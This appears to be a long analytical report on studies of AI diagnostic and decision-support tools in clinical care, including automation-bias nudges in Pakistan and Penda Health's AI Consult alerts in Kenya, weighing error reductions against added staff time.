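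The best evidence from doctors comes from Pakistan. After the 2025 trial in which planted errors lowered doctors' scores, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each worked through six written cases and could choose to open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone, and the other half also saw two cues.

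One cue stood at the top of the panel and gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind physicians that it is sometimes wrong. The other was specific to the case. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average appeared as a number with a traffic light. The trial's registry entry gives the rules for the colours:

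| Colour | Average confidence of the three models | What the researchers wanted from the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the test questions | Heightened scrutiny |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% | Continued care, without complacency |
| Green | 100% | Less suspicion, though a standard warning stayed on the screen |

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be anything from barely noticeable to large. The figure is an average over all six cases, so it does not show whether the cues made physicians more suspicious of the three good recommendations as well as the three bad ones. It also does not show which cue was responsible for the improvement, because the same physicians saw both.

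This design uses cues to direct physicians' attention instead of adding delay. Physicians did not have to wait, click on anything or justify their choice, and they could leave the panel closed. If the cues work as intended, physicians spend extra time mainly on cases where the three models are uncertain.

Nobody knows whether physicians spent longer on the red cases. The trial's registration, reproduced on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2026), lists two outcomes, the overall score and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, but not time spent. Each physician had a single supervised session of about 75 minutes for all six cases, which left plenty of time to recheck a case.

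The traffic light may also have performed better in the trial than it would in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors, and one of the three models that rated the advice had also supplied it. A model can presumably detect an inserted error more easily than one of its own. If the models miss the same kinds of error, all three might rate a bad recommendation highly, and a green light would then make automation bias worse. A useful next test would use errors that models make on their own.

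A live version would also have to consult three models for each recommendation, and on a slow connection the rating might arrive after the clinician has moved on. Some clinicians may dislike the numerical rating. For *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult written cases with AI tools and interviewed them. The clinicians disliked the language of probability and screens with several layers.

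Rahdari and colleagues also found that most of these clinicians treated a chatbot as a lookup tool, scanning its reply for one confirming detail before moving on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Writing the note also adds friction, but clinicians already know how to do it and see its purpose. The study had only 12 participants, so this finding is tentative but worth following up.

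### Hard stops

The clearest evidence that friction can change what clinicians do, but also harm patients, comes from a trial that predates language models. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a nearly hard-stop alert or to a control group without it. The alert appeared when a prescriber ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding, and it blocked most such orders.

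Prescribers dropped the order after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 14% of similar orders in the control group. Few of the steps tested with AI have had nearly as large an effect. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed, about one for every 50 alerts. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

A hard stop replaces the clinician's judgement with a rule rather than making the clinician check more carefully. This works when the rule is nearly always right. The rule in Philadelphia covered one pair of drugs with a well-known danger, and it still delayed treatment that some patients needed. Language models are wrong more often than a rule like that, so letting one block orders would probably delay the right treatment more often.

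Most other research on prescribing alerts is weaker than this trial. Only two of the 13 randomised trials reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic precaution against bias. Many of the other studies in the review compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and only about a fifth of these allowed for seasonal changes, which matter a good deal when the drugs include antibiotics.

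### Simulated clinicians

Testing friction on real clinicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers have simulated them instead. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, built a program that imitates psychologists reviewing an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress. They produced 480,000 simulated decisions from records of 276 interviews. They report that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 23%.

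This number comes from a rule in the program, not from a measurement of behaviour. For each case, the program assigns a probability to every action the psychologist might take, such as accepting the AI's rating or changing it, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks an override whose probability is below a "friction" setting, it changes the override to an acceptance. Raising the setting can therefore only raise acceptance. The researchers assumed that friction discourages half-hearted overrides, and the simulation calculated how many there would be.

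Real psychologists might respond differently from simulated ones. An extra click might make one reread the transcript and override the AI more firmly, while another might learn to click without looking. The simulation doesn't model fatigue, lateness or resentment of the software, so even 480,000 runs provide no information about their effects. It also doesn't measure staff time, because simulated clicks take up no one's time. Higher acceptance is not an improvement in itself, since it includes accepting the AI's mistakes.

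Cenacchi and colleagues present the program as a way to prepare for studies with people. It can show whether the buttons work and the records are complete, and how the results would change under different assumptions. A clinic deciding whether to add a confirmation step should give the 23% no weight.

### Why a test without a queue cannot settle the matter

In all of these experiments with human volunteers, participants who thought for another minute lost nothing, or at most did one case fewer. In a busy clinic, an extra minute makes other patients wait longer, and the added wait grows as the clinic gets closer to capacity.

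A textbook queueing formula shows how quickly waits grow as a clinician gets busier. It applies to a clinic with one clinician, where patients arrive at random and visits vary widely in length. The long-run average wait is the average visit length times the share of time the clinician is busy, divided by the share of time the clinician is free.

| Average time between arrivals | Average wait with 11-minute visits | Average wait with 12-minute visits |
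|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 48 minutes |

Adding one minute to each visit, about the time that committing first added in Everett's trial, makes little difference in the quiet clinic but adds 18 minutes to the average patient's wait in the busy one. Real clinics don't match the formula exactly, because they close at the end of the day and some patients give up and leave. But leaving without treatment is also a harm, and it can't be measured in experiments with written cases.

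People also carry out the step differently when patients are waiting. A volunteer who has to write a diagnosis before seeing the AI's view will usually make a fair attempt, but a clinical officer with a full waiting room can write "fever" to get past the step without thinking the case through. The experiments therefore mostly show how friction affects people who cooperate with it.

The studies also differ in how often the AI's advice was wrong. The AI was wrong in a quarter of Buçinca's questions, and half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial had planted errors. Kenyan reviewers found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. In the nutrition experiment, friction raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 19 points when the AI was wrong, and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, the gains and losses are equal when the AI is wrong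 about 21% of the time. If it were wrong only 7.8% of the time, friction would add about 1.5 correct answers in every 100 and lose about 4.6.

The five-point loss is uncertain and could be close to zero, and a wrong drug matters more than a wrong ingredient. Even so, the calculation shows why a step that helps in an experiment full of errors might do harm when the AI is accurate. The gain from the traffic light would also shrink. If all 7.6 points came from the three flawed cases, physicians gained about 15 points on each. If one visit in 13 involved harmful advice, the average gain would be about one point.

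The experiments were also short. The nutrition task took about 15 minutes and the Pakistani session about 75. A physician has good reason to stop and look when first seeing a red light, but may treat it differently after several months and a few thousand patients, particularly if many of the red lights were false alarms.

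## How did a Kenyan clinic network decide when its AI should interrupt?

Penda Health had to decide this while caring for patients. In February 2024 its AI tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician asked. A year later it checked every visit and sometimes made the clinician stop. Most of the evidence on that change comes from people with a stake in it. Robert Korom, first author of the main account, is Penda's chief medical officer, and OpenAI, which funded the study, helped to analyse the data. The account is still useful, partly because it describes several designs that failed.

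### Advice on request

Penda's earliest decision support used decision trees rather than a language model. Penda built them into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within 12 months, according to Korom and colleagues, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the time. But the trees covered few conditions, and clinical officers see patients with nearly every kind.

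The first, push-button version of AI Consult could comment on any condition. When a clinician asked, the software sent the visit's notes to the model without identifying details. The longest answer ran to several paragraphs and usually included a teaching point. Clinicians said this was too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a summary of at most one paragraph. The summary made up 61% of the 75,519 requests that Obong’o and colleagues counted.

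Penda's quality team audited 100 random visits and scored the AI's answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not score one visit because its notes were too thin. Penda decided to develop the tool further partly because of these results, but the scoring may have been lenient. Kenyan physicians later found harmful advice at a rate equivalent to about eight cases in 99 answers, whereas the audit found none.

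Obong'o and colleagues followed clinicians through their work and found that using the button could involve five decisions. The clinician first decided whether to ask the AI, and the other four decisions arose only if they did: which kind of answer to request, whether to follow it, whether to ask again when test results came back, and whether to use the AI's treatment plan or write their own.

Estimates of how often they did ask range from about a fifth of visits to well over half:

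| Source | Period in 2024 | Visits counted | Visits where clinicians used AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obong’o and colleagues | February to the start of October | All 258,106 clinical episodes | 56,050 (21.7%), rising from 4% to 47% |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | July to September | 78,366 consultations | 36,670 (46.8%) |
| Korom and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | About 60% |

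These sources measure different things. The 21.7% is an average that includes the slow first months and every kind of episode, including some in which a clinician has little reason to ask for advice. In early 2025, a third of Penda's visits were of kinds that Korom and colleagues excluded from their study, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines or laboratory tests, mostly because clinicians rarely write notes for them. If the proportion was similar in September 2024, use of the tool in 47% of all visits would mean use in about 70% of the visits that had proper notes, so the 60% figure is compatible with the 47%.

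Uptake also varied between clinics. In September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at Penda's Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2. Both clinics had the same button and model, so the difference must come from the staff, the patients or the way managers promoted the tool.

Clinicians also did not always use the advice they asked for. In the safety review, most requests led to no change that reviewers credited to the AI, and Penda's own audit found many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct advice. Penda's next design dealt mainly with the other problem, clinicians not asking for advice.

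### A check in every visit

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician types in one of five boxes (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis and medications) and clicks elsewhere. The record system then sends the model everything the clinician has written so far, along with instructions that summarise local guidelines, describe what Penda's clinics can do, and give examples of problems for each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action while the clinician keeps working.

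The clinician doesn't have to respond to green or yellow but must acknowledge red. If the clinician then changes the plan, the software repeats the check and returns a new colour.

The software returned 155,450 responses to clinicians who had the tool in early 2025, or between seven and eight per visit. Clinicians would hardly have tolerated that many pop-ups, so checking every visit was practical only because most responses did not interrupt them. The earliest design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell after testing showed that many useful suggestions were not serious enough to interrupt the clinician.

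This arrangement works only if red marks the more dangerous visits. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians look for errors in a random sample of notes, without telling them about the AI, and compared the physicians' findings with the last colour the model had given each part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Error rate when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
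| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, errors were more common when the colour was worse. For investigations, error rates did not clearly differ by colour, so a red pop-up about a missing test may have been little better than a random interruption. The table also shows how much Penda left to the clinician's discretion. Physicians found an error in more than half of the treatments that ended on yellow, which clinicians could ignore, and in a third of those that ended on green. However, the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, which probably makes the colours look less informative than they are.

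### Timing, thresholds and speed

Penda first tried running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy, which would have meant fewer interruptions. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. If the check runs too early, however, the model criticises unfinished notes. After several attempts, Penda settled on running it when the clinician leaves a box in the notes.

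That choice created a loop. A red warning about an earlier box could appear while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes. The software treated closing the warning as leaving the notes, so it checked the half-written notes and could put up another red warning. Penda found the loop in testing, and its engineers changed the software so that acknowledging a warning no longer started a check.

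Penda adjusted how easily the model gave a red warning, mostly by rewriting the examples in its instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, still triggered red warnings because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history had also triggered red warnings. Asking for this information was reasonable, but Korom and colleagues decided that meeting every request would have changed Penda's note-taking too drastically, so they set a looser threshold. Penda chose to let some real gaps pass without a pop-up so that clinicians would keep paying attention to the remaining warnings.

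Other warnings called for things that clinicians could not or did not normally provide. For example, OpenAI describes an alert for a child's missing blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure in children. Penda also stopped the tool from requesting tests that its clinics don't have. Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or down, and the share of thumbs down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. They rated only one response in eight, so these ratings are weak evidence about the rest.

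Penda's testing missed the tool's slow responses. Staff noticed them while watching clinicians work in every clinic, where many people were using the tool at once and each request took much longer. A late red warning can arrive after the clinician has moved on to the next decision. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. It also judged that speed mattered more than the extra accuracy of slower "reasoning" models.

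The green tick, which shows clinicians that no warning is coming, also saved time. Without it, a clinician who waited three seconds for each of seven or eight responses would have lost about 23 seconds per visit.

### The left-in-red rate

To find out whether clinicians were acting on the warnings, Penda tracked the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last assessment of at least one part was still red. A high rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the warnings, had not read them, or had read them and disagreed.

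The rate means little without a comparison, because a red assessment can clear without any prompting when the clinician fills in a missing detail later in the visit. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, logging the model's responses without showing them. One patient in the shadow-mode group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the software logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them.

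The researchers also tracked how many visits "started red", meaning that the model's first assessment of some part of the visit was red.

| | Clinicians who saw the alerts | Clinicians in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, start of February 2025 | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after coaching began | 20% | 40% |
| Started red, start of the study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of the study | 35% | 45–50% |

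At first, the red pop-ups made almost no difference. Clinicians had been trained and already had to acknowledge each red alert, but they left about as many visits in red as colleagues who saw no alerts. Penda's team reviewed the alerts and found that most were good.

Technical faults explain some of this. Red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks, and some came too late because the system responded slowly. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in this period. The system had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the system did not yet record acknowledgements.

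Whether alerts helped also depended on how clinicians worked. According to OpenAI, they often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important these were. Some also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when an alert about the prescription was useful only if the clinician called the patient back. Penda coached these clinicians to write during the visit and wait for the check before taking the next step, which was a major change for some of them. The tool therefore required clinicians to work in a certain order, in addition to making them click more.

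From March, Penda also worked to change how clinicians thought about the alerts. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases where a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Each clinic had a "peer champion" who showed others how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback. Penda sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and decile rank among colleagues, and many were surprised by how they compared. Managers praised the clinicians and clinics that did well.

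The left-in-red rate of clinicians who saw the alerts then fell to 20%, although the pop-up and compulsory click had not changed. A confirmation step guarantees only that a warning appears and that somebody dismisses it. The clinician's response depends on whether they expect the warning to be worth reading and whether there is still time to change the plan.

The coaching's share of the fall can't be determined, because Penda was fixing the software at around the same time and every clinician with the tool received the whole package. Looser thresholds probably don't explain the gap between the groups, since they should have lowered the rate in shadow mode as well. Physicians' ratings of the notes also suggest that something besides the software contributed, because they showed a clear drop in diagnosis and treatment errors only in the coached period.

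Coaching did not work equally well for everyone. The clinician at the 10th percentile, whose rate was lower than that of about 90% of colleagues, left 20% of visits in red at the start and none by the end. The clinician at the 90th percentile got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that clinicians with high rates had disengaged from the tool.

The effort also moved some of the work from clinicians to managers. Korom and colleagues do not report how many hours the coaching took, but somebody had to analyse the logs, prepare the cases and visit the clinics. A single rural clinic with two staff could install the same software but would have nobody to do this work, so its results might be closer to those Penda saw in February than in April.

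### What clinicians learned

The left-in-red rate can fall because clinicians fix more problems after a warning or because they make fewer mistakes in the first place. The table above can be used to roughly separate the two effects. At the end of the study, among clinicians who saw the alerts, 35% of visits started red and 20% ended red, a drop of 15 points. In shadow mode, where clinicians saw no warnings, 45% to 50% started red and 40% ended red, a drop of 5 to 10 points.

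Of the 20-point gap between the groups in the left-in-red rate, about 10 to 15 points came from visits that no longer started red. The other 5 to 10 points came from clinicians clearing more warnings once they appeared. The split is approximate because an assessment that starts green can turn red later, but it suggests that at least half of the alerts' effect came from changing what clinicians wrote the first time, before an alert appeared.

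This is good news for clinics with little time, because clinicians are not interrupted by warnings about mistakes they no longer make. It would also be the opposite of the skill loss researchers feared after the Polish colonoscopy study.

However, clinicians may have learned to write notes that trigger fewer red alerts without improving their medical skills. Their notes were longer than their colleagues' from the start, at about 500 characters against 400, and reached about 600 against 490 by the end. A longer note can reflect a more careful examination or just more typing, and either could prevent a red alert for missing information.

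Korom and colleagues partly answer this. First assessments of treatment were also red less often, by about 10 to 15 percentage points, while the rate in shadow mode stayed flat. Typing more can fill a gap in the history, but it probably does less to hide an unnecessary antibiotic, so some real learning seems likely. Penda could find out whether it lasts by switching these clinicians to shadow mode for a few months and tracking how many of their visits start red.

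### A thousand red alerts

The left-in-red rate relies on the model to judge whether the clinician has dealt with the model's own warning. In the later randomised trial of AI Consult, which ran from April to July 2025, Kenyan family physicians made this judgement instead. They reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rating the AI's advice, how far the clinician followed it, and whether the decision to follow it or not was justified. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool during the trial.

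| What the clinician did | Alerts | Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | Neutral advice | Advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | Clinician's decision unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 40 | 42 | 716 |

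The physicians rated 918 alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Red alerts that stopped clinicians were therefore usually justified.

Clinicians followed part of the advice in 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions and none of it in 214, so the total does not mean that they ignored seven warnings in ten. The physicians seem to have treated anything short of full compliance with good advice as a failure.

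A clinician could comply with only part of an alert, because one alert can contain several recommendations. In OpenAI's example of the patient with anaemia, the alert recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering further tests and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician added the diagnosis, but the list of completed tests stayed the same. A strict reviewer might call that partial compliance. A clinician who knew that the patient could not afford another test might agree, but would probably consider it justified.

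Clinicians followed at least part of the advice in 712 of 918 cases (78%) when it was safe, and in 25 of 42 (60%) when it was unsafe or inappropriate. In the review of 2024 visits, by contrast, they took up harmful advice at a higher rate than helpful advice.

Better judgement and the design may both explain some of the change. In the 2024 review, a clinician who did nothing often counted as following seriously harmful advice. A red alert nearly always flags a problem with what the clinician has written, so doing nothing means rejecting the alert. Inertia therefore makes clinicians seem more willing to accept bad advice in the 2024 review, and less willing to accept advice in the trial, than they really were. The 42 bad alerts are also too few for a precise comparison.

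The trial shows most clearly why clicking "acknowledge" is different from considering a warning. Clinicians would have acknowledged close to 100% of the alerts whether they read them or not. They did not follow 232 alerts at all. Some probably read the advice and disagreed, while others closed the box to get on with the visit, and the log would look the same for both. The physicians thought only 18 of these 232 decisions were justified, but a poor decision can follow careful thought, so this doesn't show how often clinicians skipped the advice without reading it.

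The left-in-red rate is more informative than a count of clicks, but it can still differ from the experts' judgment. If a clinician acts on half of a warning and the colour changes from red to yellow, the case counts as a success under Penda's measure, though the trial's physicians would probably have called the decision unjustified. A clinician can also clear a warning by editing the notes without changing the patient's care. The trial's version of the software made this easier by helping clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record.

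The measure also penalises clinicians who are right to reject a warning. In the trial, clinicians rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts outright, and those visits could easily have ended in red. The best possible left-in-red rate is therefore probably a little above zero, but at least a tenth of Penda's clinicians had reached zero by the end of the rollout. Some may have had no bad alerts, or may have explained their reasoning in the notes until the alert cleared. But if about 4% of red alerts are wrong, a clinician who clears every one over hundreds of visits is probably following some bad advice, and Penda's ranking would place that clinician in the top tenth.

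## How much staff time did the checks take, and what did patients gain?

Responding to an alert takes time, even when the alert is wrong. Two large studies at Penda compared visit length, clinicians' errors and patients' health with and without AI Consult. Korom and colleagues studied Penda's rollout of the tool from January to April 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in a randomised trial four days after the rollout study ended. In both, physicians gave better ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but patients' health did not clearly improve. The two studies had different results for visit length.

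| | Rollout study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visits compared | 39,579 | 9,347 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Median visit with the tool | 16.43 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median visit without the tool | 13.01 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Main measure of patients' health | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
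| Patients with a result for that measure | 39% | 99% |
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

### Fewer errors, longer visits

The paper on the rollout reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives 20,859 for the first group, which matches the stated total, so the paper probably has two digits swapped. This hardly matters because the error results come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

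The 108 physicians who rated that sample, 29 of them from Kenya, scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 or a 2 as an error. The table covers March and April 2025, after Penda had started coaching clinicians. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error averted |
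|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 13.9 |

Raters found a treatment error in more than half of visits, but their guide set a strict standard. A score of 2 covered drugs that might cause minor harm, such as an antibiotic that acts on more kinds of bacteria than necessary. A score of 1 covered any antibiotic that the documented findings did not justify. The same antibiotic could therefore be scored as justified if the clinician wrote down more findings, so some of the drop in treatment errors may come from better notes.

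The tool helped with some mistakes and not others. Raters judged the medication inappropriate in 52% of visits with the tool and 59% without. They found a relevant second diagnosis missing in 27% of visits in both groups, even though OpenAI's main example of the tool's value, the child with anaemia, involves a missed second diagnosis. Wrong doses were also about equally common in both groups.

Because the raters didn't know which group each note came from, their frequent disagreements about what counted as an error probably hid part of the difference between groups, so the true reductions could be larger. In GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes, treatment errors fell 21.5%. Korom and colleagues warn that this drop could be inflated because the clinicians had been writing for a similar model.

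The median attending time recorded in the medical record system was 3.42 minutes (26%) longer with the tool. Neither the paper's abstract nor OpenAI's announcement mentions this increase.

Visits with few AI checks took about the same time in both groups, but as the number of checks rose, visits with the tool became longer by comparison. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts, which is plausible. However, editing the notes triggers another check, so the number of checks partly reflects how much the clinician responded. Clinicians with the tool also contributed fewer visits each (a median of 395, compared with 428 without it). Longer visits could explain this, but so could different shifts.

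OpenAI funded the study, advised Penda on developing the tool, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and helped to analyse the data and report the results. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The raters did not know who had the tool, so they could not deliberately favour it, and the researchers published their analysis code. The funding is more of a concern for what the authors chose to emphasise. For example, they left the longer visits out of the abstract.

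Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than four in ten answered. The small difference between the two groups in how many still felt unwell could easily be due to chance. Patients in both groups were also about equally likely to return to Penda unexpectedly, see a pharmacist or go to another clinic.

Patients' reports may be a poor guide to whether they received good treatment. Among patients who received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Some patients presumably want an antibiotic and look for one elsewhere if the clinician refuses. A tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve treatment while increasing the share of patients who seek care elsewhere.

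### Better notes, but little change in health

The randomised trial followed patients more closely. It enrolled 9,691 people at 16 clinics and included 9,347 of them in the main analysis. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. This agrees with the rollout study. However, clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some of the AI's wording.

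Agweyu and colleagues found less change in what clinicians did for particular conditions. Clinicians with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, and clinicians without it gave them to 79%. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

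Patients spent about 15 US cents less each on antibiotics with the tool (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), while the language model cost about 4 cents per patient. That comparison leaves out clinicians' time, which could easily cost more than the 11-cent difference.

Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two of the physicians judged each reported event. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 among 4,654 whose clinicians did not. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and the reviewers attributed none of these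 events to the tool.

Physicians in the rollout study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The two groups of physicians used different standards, but most of the errors found on paper evidently did not cause a failure within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better decisions may therefore lead to only small changes in health, and detecting these would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

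### Why the adjusted result reversed the raw one

Failures were slightly more common with the tool, but the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, favours the tool. In the raw counts, the odds of failure (patients who had a failure divided by patients who did not) were about 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it. The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

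The clinics matter because the two groups of patients were spread differently across them. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and clinicians without it saw 401. The counts were 90 with the tool and 585 without it at Pipeline, and 329 with it and 24 without it at Kawangware. In the rollout study, Penda had randomly split the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe no such balancing in the trial.

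An uneven mixture can reverse a result. In an invented example, clinic A treats sicker patients than clinic B, and the tool reduces failures at both.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 failures in 200 patients (4%) | 24 failures in 800 patients (3%) |
| Clinic B | 8 failures in 800 patients (1%) | 1 failure in 200 patients (0.5%) |
| Both clinics | 16 failures in 1,000 patients (1.6%) | 25 failures in 1,000 patients (2.5%) |

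The tool looks worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures were common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this problem. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

Something similar probably happened in the trial, though the article doesn't give the failure counts for each clinic that would confirm it. Differences between clinicians could also contribute, since a few clinicians with many failures can shift a raw total based on fewer than 200 events. The researchers' estimates favoured the tool at 14 of 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 are not independent confirmations.

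The adjusted estimate deserves more weight than the raw rates, because the groups were unevenly spread and the adjustment was part of the main analysis. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a slight increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a reprint of the NPR story about Vyonne Njeri, describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds, and a reader would not guess that the group with the tool had slightly more failures before adjustment.

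### Why only one study found much longer visits

The trial's median visit length was the same with and without the tool, but the middle half of visits lasted from 8 to 17 minutes with it and from 7 to 17 minutes without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimated a difference of between zero and one minute and described visits with the tool as slightly longer. They added this analysis after the trial and did not adjust it for the clinic, so the uneven mixture of clinics that probably distorted the failure rates could have distorted the times too. For instance, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and only 9% of the others, so if visits there are unusually short, they would pull down the median for the tool.

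The studies may also have timed different things. Without the tool, the median time was 13 minutes in the rollout study and 11 in the trial, although the two took place in nearly the same clinics only weeks apart. Korom and colleagues call their measure both "attending time" and "visit duration" and do not define when timing starts or stops. If it runs from when the clinician opens the record until they close it, it could include time when the patient is at the laboratory and the clinician is seeing someone else. The 3.42 minutes would then overstate staff time.

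Coaching is another likely reason. During the rollout, Penda taught clinicians who had the tool to write their notes while the patient was present, wait for the AI's check and act on red alerts, which takes longer than closing a pop-up. This may also have moved some typing from after the visit into the visit, which would lengthen the visit by more than it increased clinicians' total work. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement, and clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the reviewed red alerts.

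The software had also changed. Penda had fixed the slow responses in the first weeks of the rollout, and the copying feature in the trial's version may have saved typing.

Some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had probably already used AI Consult for ten weeks. The two studies ran back to back in a network with little more than 100 clinical officers, so many of the same clinicians must have worked in both, and a fresh randomisation would have put some of the earlier users in the group without the tool. If they kept the habits they had learned, such as writing fuller notes, the groups would have differed less in both time and quality of care.

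The rollout figure is therefore the better guide for a clinic that plans to coach its staff to act on alerts, though it may include time that clinicians spent on other patients. A clinic that installs the tool without coaching can probably expect an extra minute or less, but it may also get less benefit. In February, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance.

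### Minutes per error averted

Multiplying the 3.42 extra minutes by the number of visits per error averted gives a rough estimate of the staff time needed to avert one error of each type. The ranges reflect the confidence intervals for the error reductions but not any uncertainty in the 3.42 minutes.

| Error averted | Calculation | Extra minutes per error averted | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
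| Diagnosis | 3.42 × 18.1 | 62 | 41 to 144 |
| Treatment | 3.42 × 13.9 | 48 | 33 to 89 |
| History and examination | 3.42 × 11.3 | 39 | 30 to 56 |
| Investigations | 3.42 × 27.8 | 95 | 52 to 979 |

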